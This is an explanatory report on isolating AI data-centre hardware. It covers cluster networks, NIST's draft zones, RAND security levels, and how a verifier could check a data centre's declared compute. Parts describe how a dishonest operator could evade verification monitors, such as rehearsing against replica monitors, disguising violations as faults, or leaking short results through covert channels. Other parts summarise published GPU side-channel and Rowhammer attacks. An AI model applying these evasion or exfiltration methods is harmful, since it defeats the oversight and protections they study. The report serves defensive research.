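# Physical isolation and side-channel security of AI accelerator hardware in data centres

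## What an AI cluster is made of and what isolating it means

Physical isolation of AI hardware means separating the machines that train and run AI models from other equipment, other networks and other people. Operators mostly do it for secrecy, because a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, fit on a handful of disks, and a thief who copies them has the model. A less familiar use is to let an outside party check what the owner has been using the machines for. If a cluster can exchange data with the rest of the world only through a few known connections, the outside party can do this by watching them. Both uses rely on much of the same engineering, and both depend on how much the hardware shares with its surroundings.

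### From the chip to the building

The smallest relevant unit of an AI cluster is the accelerator, a chip built for AI calculations, together with its attached memory. The best-known accelerators are NVIDIA's graphics processing units (GPUs). Google designs its own, the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU). The memory sits in stacked layers in the same package as the chip. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US standards institute NIST, explains that during training this memory holds the training data, the weights and the corrections to them, and that when the model answers users it holds the weights and a running store of each conversation. NVIDIA's current Rubin GPU has 288 gigabytes of this memory. Anyone who can read it can read the model, or at least the part stored with that chip.

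Accelerators depend on a host processor, an ordinary CPU that runs the operating system and feeds them work. In NVIDIA's (2025) reference design for a cluster of GB200 racks, each server (or "compute tray") has four GPUs and two CPUs, all under one operating system. It also has six network cards and about 15 terabytes of disk for data. A rack holds 18 servers, or 72 GPUs. Eight racks form what NVIDIA calls a scalable unit, which has 576 GPUs and a design power of 1.2 megawatts.

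The standard example used here of a pod, a group of racks cabled together to work as one computing unit, is the scalable unit. Pods have no standard size. *NVIDIA DGX SuperPOD Sets the Stage for Rubin-Based Systems* (Boyle) describes a newer pod of 14 racks and 1,008 GPUs. *Meta's H100 clusters* (Lockwood) describes a Meta cluster of eight pods, each with 192 racks and 3,072 GPUs.

A pod also contains more than one kind of accelerator, along with other equipment. NVIDIA also offers a "Vera Rubin POD" of 40 racks with 1,152 GPUs, which take up 16 of the racks at 72 GPUs each. According to James's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD*, the other 24 hold CPUs, storage, network switches and a second type of chip for running models. A wall around such a pod therefore encloses a lot of general-purpose equipment.

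All of this hardware needs electricity and cooling, so power cables and pipes enter every rack alongside the data lines. The GB200 rack has eight power shelves that can each deliver up to 33 kilowatts. Liquid cools the GPUs and CPUs, and air cools the other parts.

The building is the next level above the pod, but some clusters extend beyond a single building. According to Meta's *Building Prometheus* (2026), the one-gigawatt Prometheus cluster will span several data centre buildings in one region and connect tens of thousands of GPUs. Guo and Tomlinson note that Microsoft uses dedicated fibre to join distant sites so that they can train one model together. They warn that such links expose internal networks to public infrastructure, where an attacker can intercept the traffic.

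### The networks

A server in a cluster like this belongs to several networks at once. NVIDIA's GB200 design has five.

| Network | What it connects | Speed (gigabits per second) | What carries it |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVLink | The 72 GPUs of one rack | 14,400 per GPU, both directions together | Its own switches and cables inside the rack |
| Compute | GPUs in different racks | 400 per GPU | InfiniBand switches |
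| Storage | Servers and shared disks | 400 per server | Ethernet switches |
| Frontend ("in-band management") | Servers, users, job scheduler, internet | 200 per link | The same Ethernet switches |
| Management ("out-of-band") | Control ports of every device | 1 per port | Small switches of its own, which feed into the shared Ethernet switches |

The first two networks carry data between accelerators during the calculation. When thousands of accelerators train one model, each works on a share of the problem and they must repeatedly combine their results, which is why these links are so fast. The storage network brings in training data and takes away checkpoints, the saved states from which a run can restart after a failure. A checkpoint can run to terabytes, and it is a complete, portable copy of the model, as the Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI*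 (2026) stresses. Users log in over the frontend network, which also brings in software and outside data.

The management network is easy to overlook. Nearly every server has a baseboard management controller (BMC), a small separate processor on the motherboard. It works independently of the operating system, so an administrator can use it to restart a crashed machine remotely, replace its firmware, or read its temperature, power draw and fan speed. These abilities also make it very useful to an intruder. Guo and Tomlinson list known weaknesses, including leaked credentials and full remote control through insecure interfaces. The Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, concludes that a break-in on the management side can spread across a whole cluster, and it advises operators to give the management network their highest level of protection.

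The last column of the table matters for isolation. NVIDIA writes that the management network serves devices that should be physically isolated from users. Yet in the same design, the network's small switches connect to the pair of Ethernet switches that also carries storage and frontend traffic. From there upward, the separation is logical. The switches label each packet with its virtual network and are configured to keep those networks apart. That may well be adequate for ordinary operations, but it is a weaker guarantee than separate cables, and a diagram showing five networks can suggest more physical separation than exists.

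The Meta servers Lockwood describes have this division within each machine. Two network cards connect to the frontend and eight to the compute network, so an engineer can identify the card through which user traffic arrives.

Data can also move much faster inside a pod than across its edge. The 576 GPUs of a scalable unit can together send about 230,000 gigabits per second into the compute network. NVIDIA's recommended minimum for connecting the pod to the owner's other networks is two links of 100 gigabits per second each, less than a thousandth of that capacity. A boundary around the pod therefore crosses few data cables, and these are slow compared with the connections inside. If the storage is outside the boundary, however, much more data has to cross it, because the design provides 12,800 gigabits per second between a scalable unit and its storage. Conventional security is hard to apply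 inside the pod. The Foundation for American Innovation notes that the links between accelerators lack the checkpoints where an office network would inspect traffic.

### NIST's four zones

The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended "new technical standards for high-security AI data centers". According to ANSI's *White House Releases New AI Action Plan* (2025), the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies, the National Security Council and NIST are to lead the work. Guo and Tomlinson's draft, SP 800-239, is an early result. It adapts NIST's layout for scientific supercomputers and divides the AI data centre into four zones by function.

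The computing zone contains the accelerators, their hosts, and the NVLink and compute networks. The data storage zone holds datasets and models. The access zone connects the cluster to the outside. People log in through it, a gateway passes users' requests to the models, and dedicated transfer machines move large datasets in and out. The management zone runs the job scheduler, monitoring and logging. The BMCs also connect to it.

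The layout helps isolation by giving outside traffic one intended place to enter. Guo and Tomlinson add that some high-security sites can limit how fast data passes through the gateways there. But their zones are defined by function and do not always correspond to separate rooms. A BMC sits on a motherboard in the computing zone but receives commands from the management zone. An AI gateway can also run inside the computing zone when software agents there need it. Other schemes, including the one for Security Level 5 (SL5), RAND's highest protection level for AI models, define their zones differently.

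Guo and Tomlinson cover only the computing environment and leave the site perimeter, the building, the power and cooling systems, the supply chain and the personnel to a companion effort. This scope is understandable in a document about computer architecture, but it excludes most of the physical routes by which information leaves a cluster. The Foundation for American Innovation surveyed the most widely used older standards and found that they rarely require enough protection against unintended emissions, except at classified sites. Work on the missing parts has begun. A workshop in July 2026 included sessions on facilities, power, physical security and supply chains, and talks on an SL5 standard and on protecting AI data centres against emanations (NIST, 2026).

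The Guo and Tomlinson draft is dated July 27, 2026, and its comment period closed on September 25. No final version had appeared by early December. Private companies don't have to follow the draft for now. The law firm Wiley Rein, in *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), points out that earlier NIST publications ended up in federal contracts and that this one may too.

### Perimeter, air gap, side channel, covert channel

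A perimeter is a physical boundary around a set of machines, and someone intends to control all communication across it. It can be a locked steel cage around eight racks, with every cable passing through a single panel, or the outer wall of a building, if someone has accounted for everything that goes through it.

An air gap is the absence of any network connection across the perimeter. For example, staff might carry new training data into an air-gapped cluster on disks. People also use the term more loosely for a cluster whose only connections are a few monitored ones, and both senses appear in the literature on AI hardware. A model that answers the public over the internet can be air-gapped only in the looser sense.

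Cutting the network does not stop every flow of information, because computing has physical effects. A side channel is information that escapes unintentionally through such an effect, such as timing, power use, heat, sound or radio emission. For example, someone who can read a rack's electricity meter will see consumption jump when a training run begins and fall when it ends.

A covert channel can use the same meter and the same physical effect. For example, a dishonest engineer could plant a program in the cluster that calculates at full load for one second to signal a 1 and idles for one second to signal a 0. An accomplice who reads the meter could then slowly receive a file. This is a covert channel because someone inside is deliberately sending data over a path that was never meant for communication. The sender can choose the data and repeat them until they get through, whereas an outsider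 using a side channel has to work with whatever the machine happens to give off.

### How far apart is apart?

"Isolated" can mean anything from one job per chip to a standalone building. The table follows NVIDIA's GB200 layout from the smallest unit to the largest and lists what a user with exclusive use of each unit would still share with other users. At each level, the user also shares everything listed in the rows below.

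| Exclusive use of | Still shared with others |
|---|---|
| Part of a chip | The chip's memory and circuits |
| A whole chip | The host processors and their memory, the operating system, the server's disks and network cards |
| A server | The rack's NVLink switches, power shelves and cooling |
| A rack | The switches between racks, the storage system, the management network |
| A pod | The building's electricity and cooling plant, its outside lines, its technicians |
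| A building | The site's power supply and fibre, guards and contractors, suppliers |

The top rows describe common practice in rented computing. Guo and Tomlinson write that operators may divide an accelerator among several customers to keep it busy, and that if the memory is not properly cleared in between, the next customer may find remnants of the last one's data. Giving each customer a whole chip removes that risk but leaves capacity idle. The host is still a risk, because an intruder who controls it is very close to every accelerator in the server.

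Two customers in neighbouring racks may share an electrical supply and coolant even if no data path connects them. Because GB200 racks demand so much power and cooling, NVIDIA's design also adds a network link between the pod and the building management system, the computers that run the building's power and cooling equipment. An owner who counts only internet connections will miss this link.

People are the hardest thing to stop sharing, because technicians move between rooms and contractors move between companies. Guo and Tomlinson treat trusted employees who abuse their access as a critical risk. They now also count autonomous AI agents as insiders, because these agents have legitimate access and act on their own.

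### Secrecy and verifiability

When the aim is secrecy, isolation protects the operator by keeping outsiders from reading or tampering with the work. Guo and Tomlinson's draft deals almost entirely with this kind of isolation, but adds that a customer may also want protection from the company that runs the data centre. The Foundation for American Innovation is also concerned with theft and sabotage, at sites where one company owns the hardware and does all the training.

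When the aim is verifiability, the operator acts as the prover. It owns the machines and makes claims about them, for example that it trained no model above an agreed size or that a given cluster only answers users' questions. The verifier checks those claims but has no right to the prover's secrets. Isolation helps because it limits where undeclared work could get its data and send its results.

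Almost every safeguard changes in value when the suspect is the operator rather than a spy. Guards, access logs and the management network protect an operator's secrets because the operator controls them, which is also why a verifier cannot simply rely on them. A filter on the power line stops a spy from working out what the accelerators are doing, but it also stops an inspector from comparing the cluster's power use with its declared workload. Guo and Tomlinson come closest to the verifier's problem in a short passage on "verification-by-design", where they propose continuous monitoring and compliance results that would build trust among users, operators and exporters. They do not explain why an outsider should believe results that the operator's own systems produce.

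## Who the attacker is and how much leakage matters

How much leakage is tolerable also depends on whether the attacker is a spy or the operator. Security engineers describe these assumptions in a threat model, which covers the attacker's access, goal and what counts as success. Most work on isolating AI hardware assumes one of four threat models. When a verifier checks a prover, either side may attack the other, so that case has two rows in the table.

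| Threat model | Access | Goal | The attacker wins if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fellow tenant | An ordinary account on shared machines | Another customer's data or model | Anything useful leaks |
| Outside state | None at first | Model weights, or the ideas behind them | One usable copy gets out |
| Operator or insider | Hands on the hardware | The secrets of a customer or employer | The secrets come out before anyone intervenes |
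| Prover against verifier | Ownership of the whole site | Undeclared work | The work succeeds and the verifier cannot show that it happened |
| Verifier against prover | Its own monitors and inspectors on the site | The prover's weights, code and data | The secrets leave the site |

### Tenants, states and insiders

A fellow tenant needs only an account and a means of payment. The tenant cannot open the case or attach a probe, but can time the responses of shared parts and look for leftover data in memory. Thousands of repeated measurements can look like ordinary use. According to IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a think-tank report that draws on 21 experts, today's AI hardware is probably poorly defended against side channels, and its proprietary designs make it hard for independent researchers to study.

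An outside state starts with no access but has far greater resources. The US research organisation RAND (2024) sorted attacks into five "operational capacity" categories based on the resources behind them, and much of the later literature uses these categories.

| Category | People and time | Budget | Starting position | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise, several days | $1,000 | Nothing prepared | Hobbyist hackers |
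| OC2 | One capable professional, several weeks | $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure | Individual professional hackers |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months | $1 million | Major attack infrastructure, or an insider's access | Criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| OC4 | 100 people from several professions, a year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover from a state | Many foreign intelligence agencies |
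| OC5 | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years | $1 billion | Access that a state has built up over decades | The few top-priority operations of the most capable states |

Each category has a security level with the same number, which is the protection needed to stop it. The claims are more tentative at higher levels. An SL3 system "can likely thwart" criminal syndicates and insiders, while an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most top-priority operations" by the most capable states.

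Physical emissions become a concern at SL4. At that level the operator isolates the stored weights, limits their output rate in hardware, and blocks eavesdropping and the simplest TEMPEST attacks. (TEMPEST is the US and NATO name for standards against spying on equipment through its unintended emissions.) At SL5 the weights sit on a completely isolated network, except for copies in production use. The operator also adds noise and time delays to obscure side channels, and has eight independent layers of security instead of four. These lists are based mainly on interviews with 32 experts, whose estimates of the feasibility of side-channel attacks varied widely. The experts also disagreed about output limits, which some considered extremely useful and others ineffective and harmful to legitimate work.

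In 2024 RAND wrote that nobody could yet achieve SL5. Sella Nevo, who led that study, later wrote in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that no existing facility could both make full use of frontier AI and defend it against the operations SL5 is meant to stop. The newest assessment, RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026), is more optimistic. It concludes that operators can build SL5 sites today with proven technology. But the design is only for running already trained models, and it requires fixed software, limited connections and restricted physical access. Detailed design and prototyping are still to come, so the claim is about what engineers could build.

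RAND puts insiders in OC3 alongside criminal groups with much more money and expertise, because a robust defence against either costs about the same. The label can mislead, since a technician already has access that outsiders might need months to gain, and a state can recruit the technician. RAND's list of 38 attack methods includes bribery, extortion and planted job candidates.

The operator of a rented data centre is even better placed to attack than a technician, because it can take a server offline, open it and attach probes for as long as it likes. Customers can use confidential computing, hardware features that encrypt a workload and isolate it from the machine's operator, but chip vendors commonly exclude physical attacks from their security guarantees. A government may also back the operator. RAND warns that companies will find it much harder to protect their model weights in countries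 where the intelligence services use state power against targets within their borders.

### The covert adversary

Verification involves an even more powerful opponent. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Cankaya assumes that the prover is a government working with all of its country's companies, and that the verifier is an equally capable rival. Cankaya thinks the hardest violation to catch is the use of an approved model for a forbidden purpose, where neither the model nor the machines would look out of place. The verifier may want the prover's weights, code and training data, and it has an opportunity most spies lack because its own recording devices are inside the prover's building.

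Cankaya assumes that neither side wants to get caught, an idea from cryptography. Under this assumption, security could work against such opponents without being perfect.

Aumann and Lindell (2010), in *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, studied parties who compute a joint result from private inputs, as in an electronic auction. Cryptographers had usually assumed that a dishonest party was either "semi-honest" or "malicious". A semi-honest party follows the rules but tries to learn more than it should from the messages it receives, while a malicious party may do anything. Protection against malicious parties was usually too slow for practical use. Aumann and Lindell proposed a covert adversary, which may also do anything but weighs the benefit of cheating against the risk of being caught.

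Their definition measures that risk with a deterrence factor, ε, which is greater than 0 and at most 1. If a strategy would let someone cheat successfully with probability *p*, the honest parties must detect cheating with probability at least ε × *p*. Spot checks can achieve this with little work. In one of their protocols, a party prepares several scrambled copies of the same calculation, and the other party opens all but one for inspection before using the last. If one of ten copies has been doctored, there is a one-in-ten chance that it is the one left unopened.

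The definition covers detection but does not set a penalty. Cankaya's version of the model includes a penalty, and cheating is not worthwhile when the probability of detection times that penalty exceeds the expected gain. Suppose a secret training run is worth 10 units to a prover and the verifier would detect it one time in five. The penalty must then exceed 50 units to make cheating not worthwhile.

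This calculation assumes that the prover keeps the gain from cheating even when caught. Aumann and Lindell compare this to letting a captured bank robber keep the money, which weakens the deterrent. If the prover lost the gain whenever it was caught, a penalty above 40 would be enough. In AI, the prover will often keep the gain, because nobody can make a government forget the result of an experiment.

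Cankaya argues that the model favours the defender, because a covert cheat has to stay hidden every time and the verifier needs to catch only one violation. In ordinary security, it is the attacker who needs only one success. The verifier can therefore rely on random samples and keep adding layers of detection until cheating is not worth the risk. If each hidden job has an independent 1 per cent chance of discovery, the chance that at least one of *n* jobs is discovered is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is about 10 per cent for ten jobs and 95 per cent for 300.

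MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) applies the same reasoning to hidden transmitters. It adds a psychological element, in which the verifier can announce a minimum sensitivity for its sensors but keep the true figure secret.

The argument is convincing for cheating that has to go on for a long time, but much weaker for a single short job of great value, judging by the 10 per cent figure. It is also weak for protecting secrets, because a thief who gets caught after copying the weights still has them. A prover therefore has to worry more about a spying verifier than the verifier does about small amounts of hidden work.

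### Rehearsals, false alarms and excuses

The 95 per cent figure depends on the jobs carrying independent risks. A prover could buy the same equipment, rebuild the monitoring system in secret and practise until an evasion worked every time. Cankaya acknowledges this problem. The proposed design uses off-the-shelf parts so that governments can install it in weeks or months, but this also makes practice easier because the prover can buy the same parts. After a successful rehearsal, the 300 jobs largely share a single risk, which is that the real installation differs from the replica.

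Cankaya replies that the prover would still have to get through every layer of defence at once, on every attempt. The prover would have to make the monitor produce false records that also pass later checks, because the verifier would notice missing records if the monitor were switched off. Under the proposal, the verifier receives commitments, which are cryptographic hashes that fix what the data were without revealing them. The verifier can then demand an examination of randomly chosen records long afterwards. This is a good answer to the problem of rehearsal, since the prover cannot practise against inspection software that does not exist yet.

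Keeping the sensors' sensitivity secret would help for the same reason, but a prover who can test a sensor thoroughly will also learn how sensitive it is. Cankaya wants both sides to check that the sensors behave as specified, and the prover has good reason to insist on this, since a sensor could be a spying device.

False alarms are a more basic difficulty. Aumann and Lindell require that honest parties accuse a party of cheating only if it did cheat. No data centre can guarantee this. A record may fail to match because a cosmic ray flipped a bit in memory or the checking software misjudged an unusual case. Cankaya expects the system to screen millions of workloads a day. At a million checks a day, an error rate of one in a million would produce one false alarm a day on average. If the verifier treated each false alarm as a violation, the agreement would soon collapse.

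Frequent innocent faults also give a cheat an excuse. Aumann and Lindell describe a party that should send a random bit but always sends a 1. No single run can prove the cheating, because an honest party would send a 1 half the time. A prover could similarly choose violations that resemble common malfunctions. The prover is punished only if the verifier can prove the violation. If the verifier detects half of all violations but can prove only a fifth of those, the prover faces a 10 per cent risk of punishment instead of 50 per cent, and the penalty has to be five times as large to have the same effect.

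Cankaya proposes tests before deployment to learn which errors are typical. When an anomaly occurs, the prover would follow an agreed procedure, disclosing more and more until both sides can attribute the anomaly to error or malice. The working paper does not design this procedure, which Cankaya regards as partly a political matter. The procedure would also need to protect against abuse by the verifier, which might use faults to demand more data if it could trigger them on purpose. Cankaya notes that each deliberate fault can also leak one bit. The two sides would therefore agree on a maximum rate of faults.

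Cankaya calls the threat-model section "under-developed" and asks security experts to criticise it. The defender plausibly has the advantage where an attacker must cheat often and the verifier can tell cheating from a malfunction. Whether a verifier could tell them apart in a working data centre depends on error rates that nobody will know until someone builds and tests the system.

### What 5 kilobits per second can carry

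MIRI recommends that a verifier tolerate covert leakage of a few kilobits per second, because stopping every bit would cost much more. The parts for its proposed combination of enclosures, filters, jammers and inspections would cost less than 1 per cent of the cluster's price, according to an estimate based on three weeks of research. The allowance is an upper limit on what physics would permit, and a real hidden transmitter would probably be slower.

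The time needed to send something is its size in bits divided by the rate. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at 8 bits each, comes to 560 billion bits. Sending them at 5,000 bits per second would take 112 million seconds, or about three and a half years. The table gives the same calculation for other items.

| Item | Size in bits | Time at 5 kilobits per second |
|---|---|---|
| An encryption key | 256 | 0.05 seconds |
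| A 1,000-word answer | 48,000 | 10 seconds |
| A 20-kilobyte program | 160,000 | 32 seconds |
| A day's worth of text (54 megabytes) | 432 million | 24 hours |
| A 70-billion-parameter model | 560 billion | 3.5 years |
| A 1-terabyte model | 8 trillion | 51 years |

The bottom rows show why IAPS considers weights "uniquely defensible". They are too large to memorise and difficult to smuggle out. A 1-terabyte model leaked so slowly would be worthless by the time the attacker had all of it. But 54 megabytes is about nine million words of English, enough for a company's internal documents and much of its source code.

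The calculation has weak points even for weights. A spy who has already copied an encrypted file of weights needs only the key, which would leak in a twentieth of a second at 5 kilobits per second. The allowance may also apply many times over in one building, because MIRI describes it as a limit for each rack or pod, and a company that serves one model to many users will have copies in many pods. If 100 pods each leaked a different hundredth of the 70-billion-parameter model at that rate, the whole model would leak in 13 days. An owner protecting weights therefore needs a limit for the entire site. A limit for each pod may be more useful to a verifier who wants to stop pods from working together in secret.

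Limiting bandwidth protects the ideas behind a model less well than its weights, because some of these ideas fit into a few lines of code or a short conversation. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) extended RAND's framework from weights to the techniques that make AI systems better or cheaper. Their example is the attention mechanism of the transformer, the design behind modern language models, which an overheard phone call could have given away. They conclude that such ideas have no natural "size defense". At 5 kilobits per second, a few lines of code would leak in under a second.

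A kilobit allowance would be far too generous for one part of Cankaya's own design. To check the prover's records, the verifier would run its own programmable computers in a sealed room at the prover's site, and these computers would handle model weights and customer data in readable form. Cankaya warns that a leak of even a few bits from this room could matter. One bit can answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether a model is larger than a certain size, and the verifier could program its computers to answer whichever question it chose. The room might contain only three racks, so the two sides could guard it much more strictly than the data centre around it.

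### Hidden work with short results

A limit of kilobits per second would strongly hinder secret training across several pods, because the pods would have to keep exchanging corrections to the weights. For a 70-billion-parameter model at 16 bits per correction, one exchange at 5 kilobits per second would take about seven years. MIRI notes that an attacker could train with much less communication at a moderate loss of efficiency. Even with a thousand times less data to send, each exchange would take about two and a half days, and training normally takes a great many exchanges.

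The limit would also prevent anyone from secretly running a large service for outside users. Models produce text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and identifying one token out of roughly 100,000 takes about 17 bits. The hidden channel could therefore carry about 300 tokens per second. A pod of 576 GPUs, each producing 1,000 tokens per second, could send only about one in 2,000 of its tokens past the boundary.

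MIRI goes further and calls such bandwidths "borderline useless" for covert distributed inference (secretly running a trained model across machines in different places), particularly if the verifier also periodically wipes the machines' memory. This is reasonable for work that has to send data across the perimeter while it runs. But MIRI points out that a single modern rack has enough memory for more than two copies of even the largest models. A prover could therefore run a model entirely inside one pod and send only the question and the answer through the hidden channel. If each were 1,000 words long, sending both would take about 20 seconds.

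Many valuable tasks have this form. A model could spend a week searching for a weakness in a rival's software and return a page of instructions for exploiting it. A hidden research programme could compare two training methods inside a pod, and the most important result, which method worked better, would be a single bit. The prover would need to send in the experiment's code, but a 20-kilobyte program would take only half a minute. Large new datasets would be a problem unless the experiment could use data already in the pod for declared work, since a gigabyte would take more than 18 days to send.

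Short results might leak without an electronic channel. RAND observed in 2024 that an engineer can memorise a model's architecture, but not its weights. A prover's technicians have to enter the site to maintain it, and they could remember a number or a short description. Under Cankaya's proposal, the verifier would record who enters and which devices they touch. This would make such leaks riskier for the prover, but it could not reveal what a technician had memorised.

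Memory wiping helps against models that the prover has not declared. Once the verifier has erased such a model, the prover would need years to bring it back at 5 kilobits per second. Wiping does not help when the prover misuses an approved model, the case Cankaya considers hardest, because the prover can openly load that model again. To rule out hidden computations with short outputs, the verifier would also need a convincing account of how the prover had used the accelerators' time.

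## Leaks between workloads that share hardware

Programs on the same hardware compete for caches (small, fast memories that hold recently used data), main memory and the links between chips. When one program uses any of these heavily, it delays the others. A tenant with an ordinary account can therefore time thousands of small operations, compare the pattern of delays with patterns recorded from known programs, and infer what another tenant is running.

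*Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi, 2025) surveys attacks on neural networks that exploit shared hardware. On CPUs, attackers reconstructed a network's structure by checking which parts of a shared software library were still in the cache. On a GPU that customers used in turn, attackers worked out the dimensions of a model's layers from the delays at each switch between customers.

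Operators can also divide a GPU between workloads instead of having them take turns on it. NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) feature splits one chip into partitions, each with its own share of the circuits and memory, and NVIDIA advertises the isolation between them as complete. Recent attacks have focused on the parts that MIG does not divide.

### One attack from measurement to inference

In *PAGE404*, Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh (2026) spied across MIG partitions on NVIDIA's GH200, a module that joins a 72-core CPU to a GPU. The GPU can read the CPU's memory directly, but more slowly than its own, so the hardware counts the GPU's reads of each region of CPU memory. After 256 reads, it sends a notification to the driver, the software that controls the GPU, and the driver moves the data to the GPU's memory in 64-kilobyte blocks called pages. All partitions share the same driver and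 one set of 256 counters.

The spy needs no special privileges. It reads one page 256 times to trigger the page's move to GPU memory, where reads are faster, then counts the further reads it makes before the page arrives. On a quiet machine the count is usually 20 to 30. If the neighbour is starting a program or allocating memory, the driver is busy and the count rises. The spy then uses a new page for the next measurement, because a page that has moved cannot trigger another move. In the attack on language models, the spy took about 2,500 of these measurements a second for 48 seconds.

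To identify models from these counts, the researchers recorded 100 runs of each of 20 language models and trained classifiers on the recordings. The best classifier identified the correct model 94 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent for guessing. When they trained a classifier on a machine at one provider and tested it at another, accuracy was 72 per cent. They also estimated how many tokens one small model had processed, with an average error of 4.6 tokens.

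The test conditions made the attack easier. The models had at most about 3 billion parameters, and the token estimate assumed a server that handles one request at a time. The test across providers relied on the burst of activity when a model loads, which a server that runs for weeks may produce only once. The attack revealed nothing about the weights.

NVIDIA told Nazaraliyev and colleagues that it does not consider the leak a security issue, because the leak is coarse-grained and customers who distrust each other do not share NVLink, the fast connection between chips. The researchers reply that the spy and the victim do not need to share NVLink. NVIDIA's first point is reasonable for customers who only want to protect their model's weights, but some also want to hide which model they use.

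Two cooperating programs in separate partitions used the same shared parts as a faster covert channel, exchanging 8.5 kilobits per second with an error rate of 1.5 per cent. This exceeds the 5 kilobits per second discussed in the previous section, so a verifier could not treat the boundary between two partitions as a perimeter.

The researchers suggest giving each partition its own counters and isolating its use of the driver. NVIDIA's virtual GPU software already gives each customer a separate driver, but it does not support Arm processors such as the GH200's. The software may not be enough anyway, because other researchers have found leaks between MIG partitions through shared address-translation hardware, the divided caches and the handling of page faults. The page-fault leak worked even between separate virtual GPUs.

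### Separate GPUs, shared links

Customers who each have a whole GPU can still share the links between GPUs. In *NVBleed* (Zhang, Marquez and colleagues, 2025), a spy program repeatedly copied 256 bytes from one GPU to another over NVLink and timed each copy. When a victim sent as little as 4 bytes over the same link, the spy's copy took over 10 per cent longer.

The spy could distinguish 18 scientific and machine-learning programs by timing alone. On rented Google Cloud hardware, its F1 score, which penalises both missed and false identifications, was 97 per cent when the victim used two GPUs. The score fell to 73 per cent when the victim used eight and the traffic was more complex. The researchers tested older NVIDIA cards, the P100 and V100, whose GPUs connect directly to one another, and left the newer NVLink switches for future work.

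The spy and the victim then ran in separate virtual machines, which are software-defined computers with their own operating systems, and each had two GPUs. The spy could no longer slow the victim's traffic, but it could read counters of activity on the links. NVIDIA had released a driver update that restricts access to these counters, but a customer who controls a virtual machine can install an older driver. Using the counters, the spy identified which of 50 animated characters the victim was drawing, with an F1 score of 89 per cent.

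Zhang and colleagues created both virtual machines inside one rented machine, so their experiment proves that the hardware leaks across virtual machines, but not that Google places different customers on linked GPUs. An operator can remove the leak by never splitting a group of linked GPUs between customers. In the GB200 design, that group is a full rack of 72 GPUs.

### Power gating and the training set

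A workload can also leave a trace on a shared chip after it has finished. *GATEBLEED* (Kalyanapu, Ghanbari and colleagues, 2025), a study from North Carolina State University with a co-author at Intel, found such a trace in the Advanced Matrix Extensions (AMX) of an Intel Xeon Gold 5420+. AMX is a small AI accelerator inside each core of recent Xeon server CPUs.

The processor saves energy by cutting power to the AMX unit in stages when it is idle, a technique called power gating. A multiplication takes about 50 clock cycles if the unit is fully powered and up to 20,000 if it has been idle long enough. A program can therefore time one of its own multiplications to tell how recently another program on the same core used the unit.

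The researchers used this for membership inference, which means finding out whether a given input was in a model's training data. Their target was a 24-layer transformer that stops after layer 12 if its confidence in its answer is already high enough. Confidence tends to be higher on training examples, so the model stops early on them more often. Stopping early changes the AMX unit's activity, and the attacker's program can measure the difference without seeing the model's answer or confidence score.

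The attack was right 81 per cent of the time. It correctly flagged 78 per cent of the training examples and wrongly flagged 16 per cent of the others. If half of the tested documents came from the training set, about 83 per cent of the flagged documents would be training examples. If only one in 100 did, the share would fall below 5 per cent. The attack could therefore support an existing suspicion that a company trained on a particular book, but it would be a poor way to search a library for such books.

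The attack also needs a model whose amount of work depends on its input. The team got better results on other models of this type, including 99.7 per cent accuracy in telling whether a small image classifier had stopped early. Another model sent each input to one of two internal networks, or "experts". The attack identified the expert every time when one had at least eight more layers than the other, but only 46 per cent of the time when the gap was two layers. It would have little to measure in a model whose experts are the same size and always run every layer. The researchers expect similar leaks in GPUs but demonstrated this one only on the CPU.

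Samira Mirbagher Ajorpaz, one of the researchers, says in NC State's *Hardware Vulnerability Allows Attackers to Hack AI Training Data* that an update cannot simply patch a hardware flaw and that a redesign takes years. Intel confirmed the findings, and Lenovo released a partial fix in June 2024, with firmware that mitigates the most serious variants on its servers.

Kalyanapu and colleagues also measured the power and performance overhead of more general defences. Always keeping the unit awake uses up to 12 per cent more power, while keeping it in its deepest sleep between uses makes work up to 35 per cent slower. Resetting it whenever the core switches between programs raises power use by 2 to 12 per cent. Giving each customer separate CPU cores is a simpler defence against an attacker on the same machine.

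### Rowhammer on GPU memory

Rowhammer lets a tenant change a neighbour's data as well as spy on it. Memory chips store bits as electric charge in rows of cells. If a program opens one row often enough in a short time, charge leaks from the rows beside it and some of their bits flip. Researchers have known about the attack on CPU memory for over a decade.

Lin, Qu and Saileshwar of the University of Toronto used Rowhammer to attack NVIDIA GPUs in *GPUHammer* (2025). They produced eight bit flips on an RTX A6000, a workstation card with GDDR6 memory, and none on an RTX 3080 or an A100. Those few flips were enough to damage a machine-learning model's weights and reduce its accuracy. According to The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer*, NVIDIA advised worried owners to switch on error-correcting code (ECC). ECC stores extra check bits with the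 data, so the card can repair a single flipped bit and detect two.

In 2026 attackers began targeting page tables, which determine what memory a program may use, instead of weights. A program that flips a bit in a page table can gain access to other programs' memory. *GPUBreach* (2026) describes how an attacker can use this method to read and write all of the GPU's memory and then take over the host CPU. The attack works even with an IOMMU, hardware that restricts which parts of the CPU's memory a device can reach. Two other 2026 attacks, GDDRHammer and GeForge, also reached the host, but only with the IOMMU switched off.

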